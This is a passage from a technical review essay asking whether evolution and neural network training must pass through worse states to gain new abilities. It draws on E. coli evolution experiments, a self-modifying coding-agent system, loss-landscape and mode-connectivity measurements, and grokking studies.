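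That preparation does not seem to have involved crossing a valley. In 2015, Erik Quandt and colleagues identified an earlier mutation, in the gene for the enzyme citrate synthase, that helped cells grow on acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. The mutation was therefore useful when it arose, for a reason unrelated to citrate, and it later helped the first cells that could use citrate, though only weakly, to survive. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, wrote that the full set of preparatory events was still unknown, so a harmful step may still be found. They concluded that the lineage had to keep its potential to use citrate until competition from other beneficial mutations declined.

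The chance of a jump had risen in this population about 11,000 generations before citrate use was detectable, which would not happen at a barrier. This matters for forecasting because the rise could not be seen in population size, but could be found by replaying evolution from different dates. Replays still would not have shown when the jump would happen, and after 30 years only one of the twelve populations had made it.

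### A rugged landscape with open paths

While these experiments followed particular lineages, Papkou and colleagues (2023) measured every point of a small fitness landscape. They varied nine DNA letters of folA, the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, which gave 262,144 possible sequences. They put the variants into bacteria, added the antibiotic and calculated each variant's fitness from how common it was afterwards (*Efficient Searches in Protein Sequence Space Through AI-Driven Iterative Learning*, 2025). Only 6.8% of the variants were viable, according to *How far can you go* (2026), a review of such measurements. The landscape had 514 peaks, yet populations could reach the highest ones by many paths along which fitness rose at every step.

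The landscape has 514 peaks, far fewer than a random landscape would have. Each sequence has 27 neighbours that differ by one letter, so if fitness were assigned at random, one sequence in 28 would be fitter than all its neighbours, giving about 9,400 peaks. In the real landscape, neighbouring sequences tend to have similar fitness, partly because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The 17,774 viable variants encode only 1,630 different proteins, an average of about eleven sequences per protein. A lineage can change from one of these sequences to another with little loss of fitness, which gives it a different set of neighbours.

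Extra dimensions help by multiplying the possible routes, but they open ways round a valley only when the landscape is also reasonably smooth. If a better sequence differs at all nine positions, a lineage can make the nine changes in 362,880 different orders, and only one of them has to avoid going down. If heights were random and the destination were the highest point, each order would have a 1 in 362,880 chance of going uphill all the way, which leaves one open route on average. If neighbours are similar enough that each step towards the peak has an even chance of going up, the average rises to about 700. Detours, in which a letter changes and later changes back, add more routes.

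Other work on this enzyme points to a similar conclusion. *How far can you go* also covers a study by D'Costa and colleagues, which found that mutations interacted strongly, but that evolution could still reach the highest peak from most starting sequences. The review adds that a model trained on about 1,400 of the folA variants achieved 90% of the available predictive power, which would be impossible if the variants' fitness were random. Whether rugged landscapes trap populations is still an open question, and *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) treats it as central to the field.

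The folA map covers nine of the gene's roughly 480 letters, and it concerns adjustments to an enzyme that already works. The long waits were for new functions, EQU and citrate use. Existing abilities may usually be improvable through steps that each raise performance, even if new ones can't usually be acquired that way.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

Engineers who design a search can choose whether to keep worse solutions. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have long argued that they should, because the objectives of hard problems are often deceptive, meaning that following them leads away from the solution. For example, a maze may have a dead end beside the exit, while the real route starts by leading away from the exit. A search that rewards robots for getting close to the exit will then fill up with robots in the dead end. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, a search that rewarded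 robots just for ending up somewhere new found the exit more reliably. They use the term "stepping stones" for solutions that may score poorly but lead to better ones.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied this idea to coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it make one change to its own source code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent. The underlying language model stays the same.

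The rule for picking parents favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% gets about 0.05. The system then divides each agent's weight by one plus its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 20% of its tasks and has no working offspring is therefore about as likely to become a parent as one that solves 50% and has nine.

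Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20% of SWE-bench tasks and 14% of Polyglot tasks. The researchers also tested three altered versions of the system.

| Version of the system | Best agent on SWE-bench | Best agent on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
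| Full system, with archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The Polyglot scores come from a subset of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

The version without an archive did worst, but this is weak evidence about whether progress requires passing through worse intermediate states. It always modifies the latest working agent, even when the last change made that agent worse, so its problem is that it can't return to an earlier, better one. The version that always modifies the best agent is closer to a learner stuck on a local peak, and it scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. The gap on Polyglot is probably not due to chance, because three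 runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. But the archive may help for other reasons. The top score in any round is partly luck, so a system that always builds on the top scorer may be building on an agent that isn't actually the best.

Zhang and colleagues also point to two dips in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, where an agent scored below its parent but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. These dips are weaker evidence than the harmful mutations in Avida. The system first tests agents on 10 tasks, then on 50 more, and gives only the most promising a larger test. On 60 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 20% will often score five points too high or too low, so a small dip may be due to chance. The researchers also didn't undo the changes that caused the dips to see whether the later gains depended on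 them.

Later systems have changed how the search picks parents and what the agents can modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent's own score can be a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve, just as growth on glucose was a poor guide to which bacteria would later use citrate. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not alter the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents as a successor that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

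### What carries over to gradient descent

A single training run has no population, so it cannot tunnel. When noise pushes a network to a worse solution, no copy stays behind at the better one, and no second lineage moves in a different direction at the same time. The network is much like the population of 200, where the time needed to cross a valley grows exponentially with the valley's depth.

But evolution has to find improvements by chance, even when only one of 400,000 possible mutations helps, whereas gradient descent takes all 400,000 directions into account at every step. If a route avoids the worse intermediate states and starts by reducing the loss, gradient descent will tend to find it. The argument from many dimensions should therefore apply to networks at least as strongly as to genes, provided that the networks' landscapes have such routes, which researchers have to measure.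 Evolution has the advantage where the landscape is flat, because mutations keep occurring whether or not they help, while the gradient shrinks almost to nothing. A single mutation can also make a big change, such as replacing one instruction with another, which gradient descent cannot do when it takes short steps.

An AI laboratory is more like an evolving population than a single training run is. Its engineers train many networks, save copies during training, and return to an earlier copy when a change turns out badly, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine returns to its archive. A barrier that would delay one run for a very long time may therefore delay a research programme much less.

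Blount's replay method also suits neural network training. A researcher can save copies of a network at several points on a plateau, then resume training from each copy many times, shuffling the training examples differently each time. If later copies need fewer further steps to reach the jump, the network was making progress that did not show in its loss. If the average number of further steps is the same from every copy, the wait is memoryless, meaning that time already spent on the plateau does not shorten it, as would be the case at a barrier.

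## Measurements of the loss landscapes of neural networks

Researchers cannot draw a landscape with a million dimensions, so they pick two settings of a network's parameters, choose a route between them and calculate the loss at many points along it. Most of this work uses networks that classify images, usually from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs of 10 or 100 kinds of object) or ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes).

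### Straight lines from the start of training to the end

The simplest route is a straight line from the starting parameters θ₀ to the trained ones θ₁. The point a fraction α of the way along it is

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

so at α = 0.5 every parameter is halfway between its first and last values. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, tried this on seven models and found that the loss usually fell steadily all the way. There were two exceptions. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a wide but shallow barrier near the start, and the line for another model ran through a separate local minimum, which the actual training run had gone around. They concluded that these tasks are fairly easy to optimise, but added that they had studied only networks that perform well. That is a real limitation here,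 because a network stuck behind a barrier would not have made it into the study.

Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment on larger networks and got a different result. On CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line and dropped only towards the end. On ImageNet, with 100 points along the line, Frankle detected no drop before the trained network itself. These are test losses, because calculating the training loss on ImageNet at so many points would have taken too much computation.

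Frankle also measured the loss along straight lines from partly trained networks to the finished network. Lines starting from about step 16 of 62,560 on CIFAR-10, and from about step 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet, crossed a barrier. The barriers disappeared for lines starting after 2,000 to 8,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and after 50,000 on ImageNet. Every partly trained network still reached the end of its line, so a barrier on the straight line did not stop training.

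*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains why the long flat stretch doesn't mean much either. In a ten-layer network whose starting weights are close to zero, each layer's weights are about half their final size halfway along the line. The part of the output that depends on the image passes through all ten layers, so it is only about 0.5¹⁰, or a thousandth, of its final size. The last layer also adds constants, called biases, that don't depend on the image, and these are already at half their final size. The network therefore puts every image in the class with the largest bias and scores no better than chance. When Wang and colleagues changed the biases along the line at the same rate as the rest of the signal, the flat stretch in the error rate became much shorter, but the one in the loss did not. They also constructed a function that is extremely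 hard to minimise but slopes smoothly down along the line, and another that is easy to minimise but has a bump along the line.

### Curved paths between trained networks

Measuring the loss along a straight line between two trained networks can also be misleading, because a curved path may avoid the barrier. Suppose a network has two weights, multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should return the input unchanged. Its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both have zero loss, but halfway between them both weights are 2.125, the output is 4.5 times the input and the loss is 6.2. If the weights are 10 and a tenth instead of 4 and a quarter, the loss at the midpoint is 300. In both cases, a learner could move from one solution to the other along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 with zero loss throughout. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that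 rescaling the weights can make the straight-line barrier arbitrarily high in a class of larger networks.

Two groups found such curves in real networks, a phenomenon now called mode connectivity. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random starts and joined them by a path with one adjustable point in the middle. They repeatedly picked a random place on the path and moved the adjustable point in the direction that reduced the loss there. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, borrowed a method from chemistry that treats the path as an elastic band. Each point on the band moves downhill, but only at right angles to the band, so that it can't slide towards either end. The program adds points wherever the loss between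 existing ones is still high.

The table gives training losses. A network that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the highest losses on the straight lines are worse than guessing. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are designs for image networks, and the number after each name is the number of layers.

| Source | Networks | Loss when trained | Highest loss, straight line | Highest loss, curved path |
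|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garipov and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 |
| Garipov and colleagues | ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 |
| Garipov and colleagues | ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.10 |
| Draxler and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | not given | 0.032 |
| Draxler and colleagues | DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | not given | 0.0026 |
| Draxler and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | not given | 0.298 |

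The path in the last row is the least flat, with a sevenfold rise in loss. But in all the deep networks Draxler and colleagues studied, the loss stayed above the highest point of the path for at least the first half of training, so a barrier that low could obstruct a network only late in training.

Later work weakened the evidence for both 2018 results. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) ran the elastic-band program four times and got paths that peaked at losses between 0.5 and 1.5. They also report that, because of a bug, the other group's script had joined only networks that were already close together. However, a high path shows only that one search failed. A lower path may exist, and the elastic-band procedure already allows for this by looking for detours through a third network.

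Tian and colleagues then found better paths by another method. They moved one layer's weights a short way towards their values in the second network, rescaled them to keep their original spread, trained briefly to bring the loss back down, and repeated this layer by layer. They tested three designs, including a small image transformer, on at least ten pairs of networks each, and the training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout. With extra tuning, they kept the training loss on one ResNet-18 path below 0.006. On the ResNet-18 paths, the test loss rose while the training loss stayed low, as also happens before grokking.

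Other researchers have found low-loss paths in quite different kinds of networks. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports a curved path between two networks trained on physics equations, along which the loss did not rise. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports paths with losses below 0.0015 between networks that had already grokked modular addition. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found many-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many trained networks at once.

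### Why spare neurons remove barriers

Draxler and colleagues suggest that the paths exist because large networks have spare capacity. The two-weight network can illustrate this. It has another pair of solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every route between them crosses a barrier because w₁ must pass through zero, where the loss is ½. Adding a second neuron with weights w₃ and w₄, so that the output is the input times w₁w₂ + w₃w₄, removes the barrier. The first neuron's weights can shrink gradually to zero while w₃w₄ rises from 0 to 1. They can then grow back with both signs reversed while w₃w₄ returns to 0. The sum w₁w₂ + w₃w₄ stays at 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero.

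The elastic-band experiments fit this explanation, since the barriers shrank as networks became wider and especially as they became deeper. Barriers should therefore matter most in small networks and in networks using nearly all their capacity, and least in the large networks that AI companies train.

### Allowing for reordered neurons

Many of the loss barriers on straight lines between trained networks arise because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two neurons in a layer swap places and keep their connections, the parameters change but the output doesn't. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, calculate that a three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings. Two networks may have learned much the same function with their neurons in different orders, and averaging their parameters mixes up unrelated neurons.

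Ainsworth and colleagues reordered one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the loss again along the straight line between them. They define the barrier as the largest rise above the average loss of the two networks. Reordering reduced it to zero for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and by 67% on ImageNet. They could not remove the barriers between narrow networks or between networks early in training. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering connects by a straight line without a barrier, though ordinary training would be unlikely to find them. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without any reordering, so width may matter more than order.

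Aligning two transformers takes more than reordering their neurons, because their internal coordinates can also be rotated without changing their output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) accounted for these rotations. The straight-line barrier between image transformers trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.69 to 0.00. Between two small GPT-2-type language models, reordering the neurons alone lowered the barrier from 4.35 to 1.58, and adding rotation lowered it to 0.41. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) adjusted both networks instead of one, and reports barriers close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters and small ones for models with billions.

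A network can't reorder its units in one jump during training, so it can't follow these straight lines. They still matter because, if nearly every good solution has an equivalent copy nearby, training never needs to reach a distant one.

### What a path between two finished networks leaves open

These studies mostly look for low-loss paths between networks that can already do the task. The argument for barriers in AI progress concerns a network that lacks an ability and has to get worse before gaining it. A low-loss path between two networks that both have the ability doesn't show that such a path leads to either of them from a network without it. It also doesn't show that training would follow the path, because the search programs start with both endpoints, whereas gradient descent starts with only one.

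Average loss can also hide changes in the ability being studied. Suppose a language model needs some skill for one word in 10,000, and lacking it adds 5 units of loss on each of those words. Losing the skill would then raise the average loss by only 0.0005. A path along which average loss never rises by more than 0.001 could therefore pass through networks that have lost the skill completely.

The training run is better evidence, since it is a path from a network without the ability to one with it. If the loss over the whole training set, including any weight penalty, never rises along the way, that network did not have to cross a barrier. The loss on single batches is too noisy for this test. Runs that never gain the ability may still be stuck behind a barrier.

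### When the training loss really does rise

Sometimes the loss over the whole training set rises before it falls further, usually because the steps are too long for the curvature of the loss. At the bottom of a bowl with curvature c, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηc. If ηc is 2.1, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands 10% further away on the other side. Training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η.

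In 2020 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues described the catapult effect, which occurs when a network starts training where the loss curves too sharply for its learning rate. The two-weight network can show this if its target output is changed to zero, which makes its loss ½(w₁w₂)². If training starts at (1.6, 0.2) with a learning rate of 1, the curvature is above the limit of 2. The loss rises from 0.051 to 0.115 and 0.173, then falls to 0.099, 0.006 and almost zero. By the end, w₁ has shrunk to about 0.95 and the curvature to about 0.9, which is low enough for training to converge. In wide networks the rise lasts longer, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the width.

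With tiny steps from the same starting point, the loss would have fallen steadily and never exceeded 0.051. The network did pass through worse states, but no barrier forced it to. The detour is useful because it takes the network to a flatter part of the loss landscape, and Lewkowycz and colleagues often got the best test results with learning rates high enough to cause it.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that something similar happens during much of ordinary training. They used the whole training set at every step, which eliminated batch noise. The maximum curvature of the loss kept rising until it reached about 2 divided by the learning rate (200 for a learning rate of 0.01), then hovered just above that value, a regime they called the edge of stability. After that, the loss rose and fell from step to step but still decreased over longer periods. Some researchers use early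 oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network will grok, but an oscillation that lasts a few steps cannot by itself explain a stall of 100,000 steps.

Language models have larger rises, called loss spikes. Google's researchers saw about 20 of them in 2022 while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, they went back to a copy saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches, and the spike did not return. The same batches caused no spike when the researchers fed them to a different saved copy, so the data alone did not cause the spikes. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported training Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without a loss spike. That run may still have had small oscillations, but evidently a very capable model can be trained without large rises in its training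 loss.

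## Controlled experiments on grokking

Researchers have studied grokking in more detail than any other sudden gain in neural networks. The networks are small enough to train thousands of times, and the tasks have exact answers and known general solutions. If a network has to get worse before it can generalise, these experiments are the most likely to show it.

### The standard experiment

Power and colleagues trained networks on equations such as a ÷ b = c, with an arbitrary symbol in place of each number. The symbols did not indicate that 5 comes after 4, or even that they stood for numbers. The network had to learn how they relate from the equations in its training set, then complete the equations that had been left out. The researchers tried about a dozen operations, including addition and division modulo 97 and ways of combining rearrangements of five objects.

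Most runs used a two-layer transformer with weight decay and random batches of up to 512 examples. The best-known run, which trained on the division table for a million steps, used no weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out to show how late generalisation can come. This run is a problem for several explanations of grokking that depend on weight decay.

The delay also depends steeply on how much of the table the network trains on. For the rearrangements, when the training set covered 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make the wait five to eight times as long. The time needed to memorise hardly changed. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together, with little delay. The network never generalised on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, within the allotted steps, even when it trained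 on 95% of the table.

### A circuit that forms while test accuracy stays flat

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the clearest view inside a grokking network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. Every step used all the training examples, so there was no batch noise. The network soon fitted its training data, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

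They then worked out from the parameters how the finished network adds. It places each number on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. For inputs a and b and each possible answer c, it calculates

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where k is a frequency, the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The result is 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer. One frequency alone would leave close rivals. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

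To check this, the researchers deleted frequencies from the network's output. Deleting any of the five raised the loss significantly, while deleting nearly everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

Once the researchers understood the circle method, they could measure its growth during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the method's five frequencies remain in the output, so it measures how well the method would do alone. Excluded loss is the training loss with those frequencies removed, so it measures how well the network could do from memory. Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training data, and the circle method contributed nothing. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose as the network relied less on memory and more on the circle method. Test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400,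 as weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution.

The circle method can grow for 8,000 epochs without improving test accuracy. Suppose, for example, that for a sum outside the training set, the memorised part of the network gives a wrong answer a score of 10. The circle method's score for the right answer rises from 2 to 9, but the network is still wrong. Its answer changes when the right answer's score passes the wrong one's, and weight decay hastens this by lowering the wrong answer's score. The network's answers to many sums change at around the same time because they all rely on the same circle.

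This run is also direct evidence that the network got from memorising to generalising without crossing a substantial barrier. Training with weight decay pushes down the training loss and the sum of the squared parameters. While the circle method was forming, the loss stayed flat and the sum fell, though a plot could hide a tiny rise in either.

The two measures work only in hindsight, because a researcher needs the finished network to know which five frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures do not predict when the jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that researchers typically work this way, analysing the finished mechanism first and then looking for it in earlier copies of the network.

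### Why the network switches

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that a network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Greater confidence requires larger parameters, which weight decay keeps shrinking. A method that reaches high confidence with small parameters therefore has an advantage, which they call efficiency. If memorising takes parameters whose squares add up to 100, and the general method reaches the same confidence with 40, the network can reduce its weight decay penalty at the same training loss by shifting from memorising to the general method.

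Efficiency determines which method the network ends up using, but generalisation is delayed only if the general method is also slow to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a toy model with two ready-made lookup tables, one memorised and one general, each with an adjustable strength. Each strength was the product of two numbers, and one of the numbers for the general table started very small. The two-layer linear network described earlier learns slowly for the same reason, since each factor grows slowly while the other is small. The general table's strength began to grow significantly only around step 2,500, and that table then replaced the memorised one. The delay disappeared when both tables were equally quick to learn, and test loss never fell when the general table was less efficient.

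The toy model doesn't settle whether there is a barrier. Its penalty grows with a table's strength w as w^(2/κ), where κ plays the role of the number of layers. For κ = 3, the penalty has the same shape that creates a small barrier near zero in Ersoy and Wiesner's linear network. A solution can have a lower total loss once it is fully learned even if strengthening it from zero first raises that loss.

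The theory's best support comes from predictions that Varma and colleagues made before testing them. Memorising requires larger weights with every extra example, while a general rule does not, so below some critical number of examples memorising should need smaller weights than the rule. They took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on small subsets of the table. Below a threshold, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking, and the threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 fresh networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, just above the estimated threshold. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, 83% in one case, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs or improved in several stages. Such runs suggest that networks can stop at intermediate points on the way to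 the general solution, and that the change doesn't have to happen all at once.

If a high barrier separated the two solutions, then on the same small training set, a network that starts from the general solution should keep it, while one that starts from scratch should keep memorising. Some evidence hints at this, since the ungrokking threshold is well below the size of the smallest training set on which anyone had previously seen a network grok. But the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, so the networks that started from scratch may only have needed more training.

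Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as the division network did. They suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient solutions, though less strongly than weight decay does.

Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the delay, which is that training and test loss depend differently on the size of the network's parameters. If only weight decay shrinks the parameters once the network has memorised its training examples, halving the weight decay should double the delay, as in the later formula of Truong and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small network to imitate another one. Weight decay did not affect how quickly the network fitted its training examples, but the time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay.

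Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, using small training sets and unusually large starting parameters. With 1,000 film reviews and starting parameters six times their normal size, a network fitted its training data within 100 steps but began to generalise only around step 1,000. At the normal size, it generalised early. Like Ersoy and Wiesner, who trapped their linear network on purpose, Liu and colleagues had to create the delay by choosing a bad starting point. Networks that learn arithmetic grok from ordinary starting points, but on that task a network without the right rule does no better than chance. On digits, a network with a poor internal representation still gets about 95% right, which leaves little room for a dramatic jump in accuracy.

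### The case for two separate states

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) argue in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* that grokking is what physicists call a first-order transition, a switch between two distinct states such as water vapour and liquid water. Each state can persist under slightly unfavourable conditions because the states in between are less stable than either. The researchers analysed networks that train under constant noise for so long that their starting point no longer matters, and calculated how likely a neuron's weights are to match the rule to any given degree.

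With little data, the weights cluster around no match at all. In one of their two examples, further favoured values appear, close to a full match, once the quantity

$$u=\frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,d\,N}$$

reaches about 30. Here n is the number of training examples, σ² the noise level, d the number of inputs, N the number of neurons and σₐ² a scale for the output weights. Doubling the number of examples quadruples u, and doubling the noise level cuts it to a quarter.

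The formula describes which states a network occupies after unlimited training, and Rubin and colleagues did not measure how long networks stay in one state before changing. Their theory does include a barrier, because a partial match is less likely than either no match or a full one, and the gap widens as d grows. But the barrier applies to each neuron separately. They describe a mixed phase in which some neurons have learned the rule and others have not, like droplets forming in vapour. A network with hundreds of neurons could therefore improve gradually, even though each neuron must cross a barrier.

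A later experiment gave mixed support. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to add modulo primes of up to 397, with 50 random seeds for each setting. They trained on different shares of the addition table and measured how far the network's internal activity had condensed into a few patterns by the end. This measure changed at around 40% of the table, and the change was sharper for larger primes. A formula in which this sharpening continues without limit fitted the results much better than one in which it levels off.

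A sharp change does not have to involve a barrier. A magnet loses its magnetism at a precise temperature, but the magnetism fades continuously to zero as the temperature approaches that point. A first-order transition does involve a barrier, so training runs with different seeds should split between two states, forming two clusters. Bi and colleagues found a single cluster even at their largest primes, although another statistic at those primes pointed to a first-order transition. They conclude that the type of transition is still unresolved.

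### Counting the solutions in between

A network can also get stuck without a ridge of high loss in its way. Similarly, someone wandering at random through two large rooms joined by a narrow door may take hours to get from one to the other, even though the floor is level. Physicists call such a bottleneck an entropy barrier, where entropy is the logarithm of the volume of settings available.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for one in a one-layer transformer doing arithmetic modulo 67. They estimated the volume of parameter settings at every combination of training loss and test accuracy. Their simulation moved through the settings, adding to a combination's penalty each time it visited that combination. Once it was visiting all combinations about equally often, each one's penalty gave the logarithm of its volume. The simulation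 took 60 million epochs for addition and 80 million for x² + y.

For both tasks, the volume at low training loss did not dip between memorising and generalising solutions, and generalising solutions occupied far more volume than memorising ones. Zhang and colleagues also saw no rise in training loss along the path of ordinary training. They concluded that grokking is not a first-order transition, and suggested that Rubin and colleagues reached a different conclusion because the two studies used different networks and data.

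The volumes alone are not enough to support this conclusion, because they measure how much space there is at each loss and accuracy, not how the parts of that space connect. Suppose a wall separates two valleys, and each valley contains networks with every test accuracy from 0% to 100%. The combined volume would show no dip, but a network in one valley would still have to cross the wall to reach the other. The absence of a rise in training loss is better evidence because it comes from a route that a network actually followed.

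With no barrier to explain the long delay, Zhang and colleagues compare it to the behaviour of glass. When a liquid cools very quickly, its molecules lose their mobility before they can form a crystal, and the resulting glass settles only slowly. In training, the loss falls so fast that the gradient nearly vanishes while the network is still memorising, and the parameters then change only slowly. To test this idea, they built an optimiser called WanD, which keeps the parameters changing quickly even at low loss. A network trained with WanD on modular addition generalised after about 2,000 steps, similar to ordinary training, but with almost no gap between training and test accuracy. The overall size of its parameters rose throughout training and reached about 175, whereas the researchers had held it at 30 in other runs to suppress grokking. The parameters evidently don't have to shrink for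 a network to generalise.

Real glasses settle by crossing many small barriers, so the comparison with glass mainly counts against a single large barrier and leaves smaller ones possible.

### Slow movement and swapped parameters

Several of the same researchers then measured how a network's parameters move during grokking. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on x² + y modulo 67. The distance the parameters moved every 20 epochs fell from about 1 at the start of training to about 0.01 by epoch 100 and 0.0001 by epoch 10,000. Their path became almost perfectly straight after the network had memorised its data.

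Chan and colleagues also copied networks during training and added a tiny amount of noise, different for each copy. Copies made at the start drifted apart, while those made at epoch 100 or 1,000 stayed almost identical for a long time. They interpret this dependence on history as ageing, a typical property of glass.

Slow, straight and repeatable movement fits drift along a valley floor much better than escape by chance. A network that depended on a random push to escape would move back and forth beforehand, and its copies would escape at different times. These networks also trained on all the examples at every step, so the added noise was the only source of random pushes, and Chan and colleagues report that the networks still grokked without it. Momentum or overlong steps might carry a network over a small ridge without noise, but that crossing need not depend on chance.

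The most surprising result came from swapping the values of randomly chosen pairs of parameters within a layer whenever the network's path became too straight. The researchers undid a swap only if it pushed the training loss above its initial value. Networks with swapping generalised after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for ordinary training with weight decay. Passing through a worse state can evidently speed up generalisation, but it isn't necessary, since the ordinary networks generalised without doing so. The swaps may also help by damaging the memorised solution more than the general one, which Chan and colleagues did not test separately.

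### Short pulses of weight decay

A more decisive test is to disturb a network briefly and see whether the effect lasts. Lin and Wang did this in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (October 2026). They trained 70 networks and saved 23,926 copies during the plateaus. They then restarted training ten times from each copy, much as Blount replayed evolution from frozen bacteria. Each run used slightly stronger or weaker weight decay for 500 epochs and the normal amount afterwards. They recorded when test accuracy rose in each of the 239,260 runs.

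One of the three tasks was to tell whether two numbers have the same parity. In the main example, the network had memorised its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,625. Pulses of stronger or weaker weight decay before about epoch 5,000 moved the jump in test accuracy earlier or later in no consistent order. Starting around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, stronger weight decay consistently brought the jump forward, weaker weight decay delayed it, and larger changes had larger effects. Test accuracy was then still at chance and would not reach 90% for about another 4,000 epochs. A version of Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss gave only about 50 epochs' notice on this task.

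The pulse changed the timing of a jump thousands of epochs later, so its effect on the network's progress must have lasted. This is strong evidence of steady progress in the later part of the plateau. If the jump depended only on a random push, with no progress building up beforehand, the pulse would have changed the chance of a jump only during its 500 epochs. A network still stuck afterwards would have had the same chance of jumping as before the pulse.

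The early part is harder to interpret. Small pulses there had large, erratic effects, so the timing still depended partly on something close to chance. The network may have been heading for any of several general solutions, or it may have had to get past small barriers before the steady progress began.

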